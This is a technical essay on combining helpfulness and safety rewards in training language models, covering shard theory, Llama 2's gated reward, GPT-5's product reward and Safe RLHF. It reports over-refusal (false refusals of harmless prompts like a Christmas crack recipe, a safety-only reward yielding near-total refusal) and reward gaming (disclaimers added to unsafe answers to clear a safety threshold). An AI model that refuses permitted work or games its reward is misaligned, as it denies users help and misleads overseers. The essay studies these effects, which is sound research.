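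The team's longer forum report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, found that the best predictor of whether the mouse went to the cheese was how close the cheese lay to the top-right corner. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from it. The mouse also went to the cheese more often when the cheese looked close on the screen, even after the team controlled for the number of steps. For a policy that simply maximised discounted reward, only the number of steps would matter. The team had predicted this effect from shard theory, which is evidence for the theory. But the network is convolutional, so most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image, and nearby cheese might have more influence for that reason alone.

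The team found 11 channels out of 128 at one layer of the network whose activity visibly follows the cheese as it moves. To test whether these channels affect decisions, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely action at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

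Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, most reliably toward the upper right. This edit averaged 0.647 on a measure of how readily the mouse takes the path to a chosen square, and a similar edit to all 11 channels averaged 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so parts of the network outside those channels must track the cheese too.

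In the most relevant experiment, the team computed a cheese vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it, and a top-right vector by comparing mazes whose corners were at different heights. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and adding the top-right vector made it more likely to go to the top-right corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, and the researchers were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere.

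These results are partial evidence of separate internal parts, but the test for mechanistic inheritance is to suppress each influence without suppressing the other. The team managed this only for the cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and adding the cheese vector did not make it more likely to go to the cheese. The team also warns in the longer report that the network's goals are more complex than "get cheese" plus "go to the top right", since in some mazes the mouse goes to neither.

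The study shows that training on a single number can produce a policy with several influences on its behavior, each stronger in some situations than in others. But this reward had only one component, and the pull toward the corner came from a feature that happened to accompany the cheese. If researchers find two separable influences in a model trained on helpfulness and safety, they can't assume that each came from one of the reward models. They would have to show that one influence follows what the helpfulness model scored and the other follows what the safety model scored.

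### Finding shards in the updates

One way to connect influences to their origins is to examine the parameter updates that training makes. The forum post *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes recording these updates during reinforcement learning and training a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a set of directions and reconstructs each input as a combination of a few of them. Each direction would count as a shard, because it groups updates that changed the network in a similar way.

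The proposal is easy to carry out by hand for the two-feature policy. A prompt with only a task changes a, a prompt with only dangerous content changes b, and a prompt with both changes a and b equally. If the features vary separately, two directions describe all the updates, and they correspond to the components. If the features always occur together, every update lies along one direction and the method finds a single shard. The method would give the right answer in both cases, without any labels from the reward models.

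The post lists three obstacles to applying the method to real networks: storing enough updates takes a huge amount of memory, the autoencoder would have too many parameters to train easily, and a few directions may not be enough to reconstruct an update. It suggests working on a small part of the network or training the autoencoder while reinforcement learning is still running. It reports no experiment and invites others to try the method.

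*Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares models before and after training and finds that reinforcement learning changes fewer parameters than supervised fine-tuning does, mostly in the middle layers. This is mildly encouraging about the third obstacle, although the updates behind a change to few parameters could still have no simple grouping. *Sparsity Curse* also finds that the changes in two models trained with reinforcement learning are almost perpendicular at every layer, so directions found in one model might be no use for another. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result is not evidence that separate rewards occupy separate parts of a network.

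Even clean clusters would show only that training made different kinds of change, not that the finished network uses them separately. An experimenter could test for separate use by undoing one cluster's changes and checking whether only the matching behaviour disappeared.

### What it means for influences to compete

Shard theorists often describe shards as competing or bidding for actions, but it is unclear what this could mean in a network that only multiplies and adds. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) raises this question and suggests that training may build several loosely connected circuits, each favouring a behaviour that earned reward. Each circuit becomes active in situations similar to those in which its behaviour was rewarded. The circuits' outputs then feed into a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability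 of one action leaves less for the others. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* specifies that each circuit produces log-probabilities for the actions it favours, and that the network adds these before the softmax.

On this reading, components compete only in the sense that their opposing effects are added together, as in the policy trained on a sum. When that policy faces a dangerous task, the usefulness term adds 1 to the log-odds of complying and the danger term subtracts 2, for a net change of −1. A gate works somewhat differently, because danger removes the effect of usefulness altogether.

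Networks may not actually work this way, and *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* describes two alternatives. A network might have several "perceptual shards" that separately interpret the situation, followed by a single step that picks the action. Or it might be one big circuit in which every reward adjusts everything a little. The post found the evidence mixed in 2022. Image-recognition networks seemed tightly intertwined, transformers had some fairly independent circuits, and there was almost no evidence on networks trained by policy gradients.

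The maze study has since provided one such case, which is evidence against the one-big-circuit view but doesn't distinguish between perception and action. A commenter on the longer report asked why channel 55, one of the 11, should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might simply encode where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that a motivation is just the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, and that changing the target is one way of changing the motivation. But the commenter has a good point, because the cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and subtracting it often makes the mouse act as if there were no cheese there. Adding it has no effect, as one would expect if the network had already registered the cheese. These results fit an edit to perception at least as well as an edit to a drive.

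*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* raises a more basic objection: "shard" is only a name for some of the computations in a trained agent, and a name predicts nothing. This is true of the definition, but the stronger claims built on it make predictions that could fail. If influences add before the softmax, making a task more useful should shift the log-odds by the same amount on harmless and dangerous prompts. If training strengthens whatever was active, features that always occur together in training should share the credit. These predictions apply most directly to models that answer straight away. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reexamines the theory's main claims for agents that reason in text before acting, where considerations can also interact in the written reasoning.

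### One policy with a condition in it

"Refuse if the content is dangerous, and otherwise help" is a single rule. Almost any policy can be divided up by situation, even that of an agent with only one goal, so the existence of two sub-policies seems to show very little about whether an agent has more than one goal. Brennan and colleagues make a related point about their learning agent, which keeps separate records of how often each objective earned reward. A single score for each action could produce the same behaviour, and the agent's success does not depend on how it computes the probabilities.

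This objection succeeds against the claim that a gated policy must have two drives. A gate is in one way a worse candidate for conflicting drives than a sum, because usefulness doesn't affect how often the gated policy complies with dangerous requests. Under a sum, usefulness does affect compliance, but this may only be a trade-off like the one a contented shopper makes between price and quality.

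Despite the objection, the pieces may be more than a way of describing the policy. Two networks could follow the gated formula exactly and differ inside. In the first, dangerous content switches off the part that promotes helping. In the second, that part stays active on dangerous prompts and another part cancels its effect. Both networks comply with 12% of dangerous tasks, but the second would comply with 27% if an experimenter removed the cancelling part. Only the second contains something like a consideration that remains active when outweighed, and no test of its ordinary behaviour would reveal it.

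Blocking a network's detection of danger is a cruder intervention, but it can show whether the components are separate or merged. If they are separate, the policy will treat a dangerous task as harmless and comply 73% of the time, although training never rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests. If they have merged into two weights of −0.5, it will comply only 38% of the time, because the task itself now makes refusal more likely.

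A pull toward complying would still not be a drive to be useful. A policy with that drive would also find other ways to help, which a policy that can only comply or refuse cannot do.

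## Llama 2: a threshold that selects which score counts

In 2023 Meta used a gate to train Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2. This gate is more complicated than the one in the two-feature policy because it depends on the response as well as the prompt. Touvron and colleagues documented it unusually well, publishing the formula, the accuracy of both reward models and the scores of some individual responses, so we can calculate the reward those responses would have received.

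### The formula

Each reward model gives a response a score between 0 and 1. Touvron and colleagues also tagged the prompts in their dataset that might lead to unsafe responses. With R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, the combined score is

R_c = R_s if the prompt is tagged or R_s < 0.15; otherwise R_c = R_h

The training program then takes the logit, log[R_c / (1 − R_c)], which maps scores between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers. It whitens the results, which normally means subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then subtracts the KL penalty.

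Suppose two answers to an untagged prompt both score 0.9 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.14 for safety and the other 0.16. The first is below the threshold, so its combined score is its safety score, 0.14. The second gets its helpfulness score, 0.9. The logit turns these into about −1.8 and 2.2, so a difference of 0.02 in safety changes the reward by about 4 points. Raising safety further, from 0.16 to 0.99, doesn't change the reward.

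Crossing the threshold can lower the reward. If both answers scored 0.05 for helpfulness, the first would still get −1.8, but the second would get −2.9. A safe but useless response to an untagged prompt can therefore get a lower reward than an unsafe one.

The tag matters a great deal too. Touvron and colleagues print five scored responses to a user who wants "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. They came from models trained with increasing amounts of safety data. The last two columns apply the gate to those scores, before whitening and the KL penalty:

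| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Insulting jokes with a longer reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.18 | 0.66 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Objection, then mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Refusal with similar advice | 0.93 | 0.38 | 2.6 | −0.5 |

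A refusal gets the highest reward if the prompt is tagged; otherwise the second set of insults does, because it only just clears the threshold.

A policy could exploit the threshold by adding a disclaimer that raises the safety score above 0.15 and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. Testers saw something similar in early versions of Llama 2-Chat, which called a topic inappropriate and then gave the unsafe content anyway. Such replies could come from a threshold that rewards them directly or from demonstrations full of disclaimers, so they don't necessarily show two drives taking turns, even if they look that way. Touvron and colleagues report that the latest versions no longer gave such replies.

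### What the policy can learn from this reward

The reward for each response comes from either the safety score or the helpfulness score. The safety score decides which one counts on untagged prompts. On tagged prompts, only the safety score counts, so a refusal with useful alternatives earns a higher reward than a bare refusal only if the safety model scores it higher.

The best policy for this reward does not have additive inheritance, because the effect of raising the safety score can depend on the helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, raising safety from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 4.4 to the reward when helpfulness is 0.9, but only 2.2 when helpfulness is 0.5.

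The optimal policy is a poor guide to Llama 2-Chat because the KL penalty was weak. Touvron and colleagues set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If the rewards in a batch have a standard deviation of 2, the jump of 4 at the threshold becomes 2 after whitening, and dividing by 0.01 gives a change of 200 in the optimal policy's log-odds. No practical training run would get near that. Touvron and colleagues trained for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. What the policy inherited from the reward therefore depended mainly on the updates it had received by then.

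The policy also never sees the tag. It has to infer from the wording of a prompt which score will count, and sometimes the wording won't settle it. Suppose that the policy can't tell certain prompts apart, that a share q of them carry the tag, and that a given response gets the same scores on all of them. If the response clears the threshold, its average reward before whitening is

q × logit(R_s) + (1 − q) × logit(R_h)

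This is a weighted sum, so on ambiguous prompts a gated reward teaches the policy the same thing as a summed reward whose weights depend on how often such prompts are tagged. For the roast request, the refusal that scored 0.94 for safety earns 4.3 more than the jokes that scored 0.18 if the prompt is tagged, and 1.0 less if it isn't. The refusal wins on average if more than about 19% of similar prompts are tagged. So if an experimenter made the task more useful while keeping the danger fixed, a policy trained with this gate could look gated on obviously dangerous requests and summed on doubtful ones.

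Whitening also mixes the components, because responses scored for safety share a batch with responses scored for helpfulness. In a batch of four with two helpfulness logits of 0 and 1, whitening changes the gap between them from 1 to 1.21 if the two safety logits are −1 and 1, but to 0.28 if they are −5 and 5. More varied safety scores weaken the pressure toward helpfulness relative to the KL penalty, even on prompts where safety doesn't count. This mixing makes the updates depend on both components, but it gives the policy no information about which is which.

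### Unsafe responses above the threshold

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall 0.55).

The other 45% still receive their safety score if the prompt is tagged, but are rewarded for helpfulness if it isn't. One published example, a clear answer to someone asking how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward would be −1.3 with the tag and 3.9 without it. When an unsafe answer is rewarded for helpfulness like this, its reward rises as the harmful help gets better.

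A threshold requires safety scores whose absolute level is meaningful, so Touvron and colleagues added a term to the safety model's training that taught it to separate responses labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. This raised the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. Roughly a third of the unsafe responses must therefore have scored between 0.15 and 0.5. A higher threshold would have caught them, presumably along with more of the safe ones.

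The precision figure probably doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts. In the safety dataset, 18% of comparisons had one safe and one unsafe response, 47% had two safe ones and 35% had two unsafe ones, so 44% of the responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, about 5% of its safe responses fell below the threshold. At that rate, if only 1% of responses to untagged prompts were unsafe, more than nine in ten of the responses below the threshold would be safe. The share of safe responses that fall below the threshold is likely to be lower than 5% on ordinary prompts, since a safe answer to a cooking question is easier to recognise than a safe answer to an attack. But the gate's accuracy on untagged prompts, where it decides which score counts, remains unclear.

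### Two reward models with overlapping lessons

The safety and helpfulness scores were less distinct than this section has so far assumed, because each reward model was trained partly on the other kind of data. Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness model on all their helpfulness comparisons plus a large sample of other data, some of it from their safety comparisons. About a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, and they found that this data especially helped the model rank two responses that were both safe.

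The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model agreed with the annotator. Guessing would get 50%.

| Comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test set, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety test set, one response "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness test set, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness test set, one response "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

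The helpfulness model ranked responses for safety almost as well as the safety model did, though the reverse was not true. So when the gate drops the safety score, the helpfulness score still favours many of the safer responses, which makes the gate less drastic than it looks from the formula.

It also makes inheritance harder to trace. If researchers found a part of Llama 2-Chat that steers it away from harm, the helpfulness model could have contributed to that part as well as the safety model. The overlap in these figures may partly reflect general quality, such as clear writing, which annotators would prefer under either set of instructions. Quality is a less convincing explanation for the 89.9%, though, because large differences in the safety set will often be between a safe response and an unsafe one.

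The two scores could still differ widely. A refusal to help someone cheat car buyers scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, almost the reverse of the Ponzi answer's scores.

Later developers sometimes kept the training data more separate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on general conversation, instructions and reasoning, and a smaller safety model trained only on adversarial prompts and harmful completions. This gives cleaner components, but a gate might have to use the safety model on ordinary prompts, which it was not trained on.

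### How much of Llama 2-Chat came from the gate

The gate was only one of several influences on the model. Before any reinforcement learning, Touvron and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations of safe answers. They also had it answer adversarial prompts with an added instruction to be safe, kept only the answers that had a higher safety score than the original, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

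The next versions of the model came from rejection sampling. For each prompt, the program drew several responses, picked the one with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. The team added Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method for which they give the gated formula, only after the fourth version. Rejection sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so the logit and the whitening would not change which response it picks, and the model learns nothing from a response that narrowly misses the highest reward.

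Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated its own samples for this stage, and the smaller models learned from those samples. Before PPO began, a smaller model could therefore have picked up some of its caution as a style of writing, without any reward acting on its own responses.

Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of the model to see what safety training changed, one trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage and one without. On the safety test prompts, safety reward model scores rose with this training, and fewer responses scored near zero. On the helpfulness test prompts, helpfulness reward model scores stayed about the same. This fits a policy with a safety-related part that operates only on certain prompts. But the comparison doesn't cover how helpful the responses to the safety prompts were, which is where a gate should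 differ most from a sum.

In a second experiment, Touvron and colleagues trained six models on about 900,000 helpfulness samples and different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 samples. More safety data raised the average safety score, while average helpfulness stayed level. They present this as part of the reinforcement learning stage, but the recipe they cite is the one for supervised fine-tuning, with two passes over the data starting from the pretrained model. If the models were trained that way, the gate played no part, and the experiment would show that a network can learn to be cautious on some prompts and helpful on others simply by imitating examples of both.

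Meta's team also measured false refusals in the same models, cases where a model declines a harmless request for irrelevant safety reasons. As the amount of safety data increased, the false refusal rate rose from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases) on ordinary prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts that the team wrote to look dangerous without being so. One borderline prompt asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and the model replied that crack is an illegal drug.

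The two-feature policy made the corresponding mistake because its features always occurred together in training. Words such as "crack" and "bomb" probably had the same effect here, since they appear mostly in dangerous requests. That would explain why the average helpfulness score didn't reveal the mistake, since borderline prompts are too rare among ordinary ones to affect it.

The published scores suggest one way that false refusals can arise. When a user asked what "sex in a pan" (a dessert) tastes like, the model with the most safety data refused, and its refusal scored 0.92 for safety. The model with no safety data gave an answer that at least treated it as food, but that answer scored only 0.53. A policy trained on the safety score would learn to make this mistake.

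In the other case, the user asked the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is an abomination, and invited her for a slice after work. The model with the most safety data declined, partly because it objected to the word "abomination". Its refusal scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The model with a quarter of the safety data cheerfully accepted, and its response scored higher on both, at 0.74 and 0.91. No combination that rewards both scores would favour this refusal. The refusal must have spread from other prompts, which is evidence against the claim that the model's caution closely tracked the safety score. Both cases are single examples that Touvron and colleagues chose to illustrate a problem, so they don't show which kind is more common.

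### Later conditional rewards

Llama 2's gate replaces one score with the other, whereas the conditional reward that Liu, Dong and colleagues tested alongside GDPO's separate normalisation adds a second score once the first is high enough. In their mathematics experiments, a correct answer earned 1 point, plus another if it stayed within the length limit. A short wrong answer earned nothing, though a plain sum would have given it 1 point.

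For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the results on the AIME problems were:

| Training method and length reward | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition improved accuracy with both methods but led to more long answers. It also made the weights work as intended. With the condition, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the number of long answers, which it had not reliably done with the plain sum.

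A safety version of this reward would always count a response's safety score and add its helpfulness score only when the safety score passed a threshold. Unlike Llama 2's gate, it would still reward gains in safety above that threshold. This experiment did not test such a reward, and correctness is much easier to check than harm.

*What Broke & Why* points out that a gated reward gives a model nothing to learn from on a task it almost always fails. Making rewards for good working habits depend on correctness stopped a model from exploiting them, but only because partly correct answers opened the gate often enough. Llama 2's gate avoids this problem because responses below the threshold still receive their safety scores. Raising a response's safety score from 0.02 to 0.10 increases its reward even though the response is still unsafe.

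The clearest evidence on leaving helpfulness out altogether comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts with two different rewards. The first gave 1 point if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second used a helpfulness score, but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. These are the results without a reasoning step, on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones:

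| Reward | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to a large Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Helpfulness with caps | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The model learned to refuse almost everything when trained on the safety-only reward. Training with the caps instead taught it to give safe answers that weren't refusals, although the two judges differ on how often it succeeded. Llama 2 also rewarded responses to tagged prompts on safety alone, but its safety model gave graded scores and was trained on some helpfulness data, so it had more ways to distinguish a good safe answer from a bare refusal.

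*AUDITPLAN* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that a policy may give a safe answer without having recognised the danger. The model first commits to a plan that identifies the threat, and then answers. A safe answer scores 2 if the plan is correct and -0.5 if it is wrong. This encourages the policy to infer for itself something like the information in Llama 2's hidden tag. Oddly, after a wrong plan, an unsafe answer scores 0, which is higher than the score for a safe one. A separate safety term in the full reward has to offset this.

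### OpenAI's product of two scores

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with what it calls safe-completions, which replaced training that focused on whether to refuse. Yuan and colleagues reward every response to a safety-related prompt with the product of its helpfulness and safety scores. The safety score is 1 if the response follows the policy for its content category, 0 if it severely violates that policy, and between 0 and 1 if the violation is minor.

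The product has no threshold, so the two answers with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.14 and 0.16 would earn 0.126 and 0.144.

A response can score highly for helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by supporting the user's wider interests with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with good alternatives 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.095, 0.1 and 0.6, so the policy is rewarded for finding some way to help even when it can't safely do what was asked.

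Yuan and colleagues tested this with two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to refuse and one trained with safe-completions. Human reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model's unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful, which could well be an effect of a reward that takes severity into account.

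However, the two models also differed in their supervised training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the product. The safe-completion model was trained to choose among a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. This training alone could account for much of the result. OpenAI has continued with the approach, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on safe completions for ordinary conversations, for users under 18 and for agents.

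### Which kinds of inheritance these rewards favour

All these rewards favour behavioural inheritance, but in different cases. Llama 2's gate rewards the policy for higher safety scores on tagged prompts and on any response whose safety score is below the threshold, and for higher helpfulness scores everywhere else. The product rewards it for raising both scores on nearly every safety-related response.

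They differ more on additive inheritance. The table assumes that the policy can tell which prompts are tagged and reaches the optimum:

| Reward | When helpfulness counts | One separate term per component? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's gate | On untagged prompts, if safety is at least 0.15 | No |
| Safety, plus helpfulness above a threshold | If safety reaches the threshold | Only among responses above it |
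| Helpfulness × safety | In proportion to safety | No |
| Logarithm of helpfulness × safety | By the same amount at any level of safety | Yes |

The last row is close to the transformed sum that Wang and colleagues proposed. Taking the logarithm turns the product into log R_h + log R_s, so raising safety from 0.1 to 0.9 always adds 2.2 to the reward. This rescaling can change whether the policy has additive inheritance, even though it ranks any two responses in the same order as the raw product.

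In terms of mechanistic inheritance, training with a gate on the prompt favours an internal detector of dangerous requests, because the policy has to respond to those requests differently. It doesn't require the policy to estimate how safe each possible answer would be. Training on the product pushes the policy more towards making that estimate, because two answers to the same request can receive very different rewards depending on how much detail they give. But a network could learn to predict the product directly, without estimating its two factors separately.

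GPT-5's product reward makes motivational inheritance harder to detect, because it directly rewards the model for declining a request and then offering safe alternatives. If Llama 2-Chat does the same on a tagged prompt, the behaviour may come from its demonstrations, even though helpfulness earned no reward there. Meta instructed the people writing those demonstrations to explain the risks and then add further information where possible, so the model had seen the pattern before the gate applied.

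## Safe RLHF: a safety weight that moves during training

Llama 2's gate and GPT-5's product each apply one formula throughout training. Safe RLHF, which a team at Peking University introduced in 2023, adjusts λ, the weight on the safety cost, to change the balance between helpfulness and safety as the policy improves. This matters for inheritance because two different weightings of the same scores carry more information than one.

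### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues train a reward model R on rankings for helpfulness and a cost model C on rankings for harm. Annotators also label each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. These labels are used to make a cost of 0 the boundary between safe and harmful answers. The cost model is trained to rank each harmful answer as more harmful than an imaginary answer of cost 0, and each safe answer as less harmful. A cost of 2 therefore corresponds to an estimated chance of harm of about 88%, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

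Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise J_R = E[R(x, y)], subject to J_C = E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The limit on average cost is −d, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The Lagrangian method turns the problem into

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ J_C

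When the average cost is over the limit, J_C is positive and the expression grows with λ, so the maximisation raises λ and increases the penalty for the violation. When the average is under the limit, the best λ is zero. Training alternates between small updates to the policy and small updates to λ, without solving either half completely.

### How the weight moves

The policy's reinforcement learning loss is

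[L_R − λ L_C] / (1 + λ)

where L_R and L_C are PPO losses, each with its own advantages and its own critic. Lowering the loss makes a response more likely if it was more helpful than expected and less likely if it was more harmful than expected. The formula clips the two components separately, whereas the code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library of similar algorithms, merges the two advantages before the update.

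After each policy update, λ changes by the rule

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α λ(k) J_C

Here α is a learning rate, and the program estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs. In the third round, Dai and colleagues set α to 0.04 and started λ at 1. Suppose that the average cost is 2 above the limit. The first update adds 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08 to ln λ, which raises λ to about 1.083. The second adds 0.04 × 1.083 × 2, or about 0.087, which raises it to about 1.181. The last column follows a response that is one point more helpful and one point more costly than expected:

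| Updates to λ | λ | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on cost | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.480 | 0.520 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 1.181 | 0.458 | 0.542 | −0.083 |

The response goes from neutral to discouraged, although neither advantage has changed.

Because λ also appears on the right-hand side of the update rule, it rises faster than it falls. Starting from 1, λ would pass 2 at the seventh update and 60 at the fourteenth if the average cost stayed 2 above the limit. If the cost stayed 2 below the limit, λ would fall only to 0.46 after fourteen updates. In practice the cost falls as λ rises, but λ can stay high after the policy has met the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes oscillation and overshoot as a general problem with such multipliers, because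 they respond to accumulated violations. The paper's remedy also takes into account the current violation and its rate of change.

### Helpfulness loses ground to the KL penalty

Raising λ has a side effect, which comes from the way the program handles the KL penalty. Write K for log(π/π_ref). Dai and colleagues subtract half the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost, so the combined signal is

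[(R − (β/2)K) − λ(C + (β/2)K)] / (1 + λ) = (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2)K

The weight on helpfulness is 1/(1 + λ), while the weight on the KL penalty is β/2 for any λ. As λ rises, the weight on helpfulness therefore falls relative to both the KL penalty and safety.

At a fixed λ, the best policy for this signal adds 2/(β(1 + λ)) to a response's log-odds for each point of helpfulness and subtracts λ times as much for each point of cost. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives:

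| λ | Log-odds per point of helpfulness | Log-odds per point of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 |
| 3 | 5 | −15 |
| 9 | 2 | −18 |

The sizes always add up to 20, so safety can gain influence only if helpfulness loses it. Without the division and the split, the signal would be R − λC − βK. Helpfulness would then have a size of 10 at every λ, and safety's influence could grow without limit.

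The effect extends to prompts that raise no safety concerns. Suppose two equally harmless answers to a cooking question differ by 0.1 in helpfulness. If λ rises from 1 to 3 because the policy is giving harmful answers to other prompts, the optimal policy's preference for the more helpful cooking answer falls from 1 to 0.5 in log-odds. The optimal policy for any given λ is still additive, but how strongly it favours helpful answers depends on how harmful the policy's answers to other prompts have been.

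GRPO can have a similar side effect because it normalises the total reward. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, under this normalisation, changing one multiplier also changes the other components' share of the update. Normalising each component first, as GDPO does, made the multiplier more stable in practice.

### What the policy can learn from a moving weight

Each update still uses an ordinary weighted sum. The policy never receives λ as input, so it can't learn to be more careful when λ is high. λ tracks average cost and doesn't depend on the prompt, so training applies the same value to a cooking question and a request for a weapon. The two critics estimate reward and cost separately, but developers discard them after training.

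A policy could take λ as an input. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) train one such policy across many values of λ and keep updating λ while the policy is in use. To do this well, the policy has to respond differently to the same situation as λ changes. If a language model trained this way reached the optimum, an experimenter could vary λ and work out both components from the resulting log-odds.

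Safe RLHF gives the policy no such input, but its training history does contain information that a fixed sum lacks. The argument for this is an inference from the formulas and not a result that Dai and colleagues report. Suppose the same response has a combined score, R − λC, of 0.5 when λ is 1 and −1 when λ is 2. Then

R − C = 0.5 and R − 2C = −1, so C = 1.5 and R = 2

The first score alone would also fit a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0, or any other pair that differs by 0.5. The second score rules out all but one pair. (The program divides each score by 1 + λ, giving 0.25 and −0.33, so one has to multiply by 1 + λ before solving for the pair.) With a fixed sum, the engineers' split into reward and cost is only one of many that fit the totals. Changing the weight removes that ambiguity as long as the reward and cost models stay the same, as they do within a round.

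Someone who didn't know the values of λ could still recover the costs across responses, up to a common scale, because subtracting one combined score from the other cancels R and leaves a multiple of C. They could recover helpfulness less completely, because an unknown multiple of the cost could still be mixed into it.

But nothing makes the policy store this answer. Training updates the policy without giving it a record of the scores and their matching λ values, and the policy will rarely produce the same long response twice. Later updates also overwrite earlier ones. If λ settles at 1.5 and training reaches the optimum, the policy will be the best one for a fixed weight of 1.5, regardless of λ's earlier values. Someone who examines only that policy therefore can't resolve the original ambiguity.

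Changing λ during training might still lead the network to keep the components in separate parts, but the two-feature policy suggests that this depends on the training prompts. There, complying earns 1 point of helpfulness for a clear task and loses 2 points for dangerous content. Suppose λ rises from 1 to 2, ignoring the division by 1 + λ. If the features vary separately, the best weight on danger goes from −2 to −4 and the weight on the task stays at 1. If the features always occur together, every update still changes both weights equally, so they go from −0.5 each to −1.5 each, and the change in λ can't separate them.

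### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model based on the first LLaMA, in three rounds to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Their annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Helpfulness improved too. The team measured it with Elo ratings, which summarise the results of many pairwise comparisons:

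| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | +363.86 | +237.98 |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point gain means people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time, and a 238-point gain corresponds to about 80%.

λ behaved as the update rule requires. In the first round it fell when the policy's average cost met the limit, which Dai and colleagues credit with preventing the policy from becoming needlessly cautious. In the third round, when the policy was already fairly safe, training mostly maintained harmlessness while helpfulness rose.

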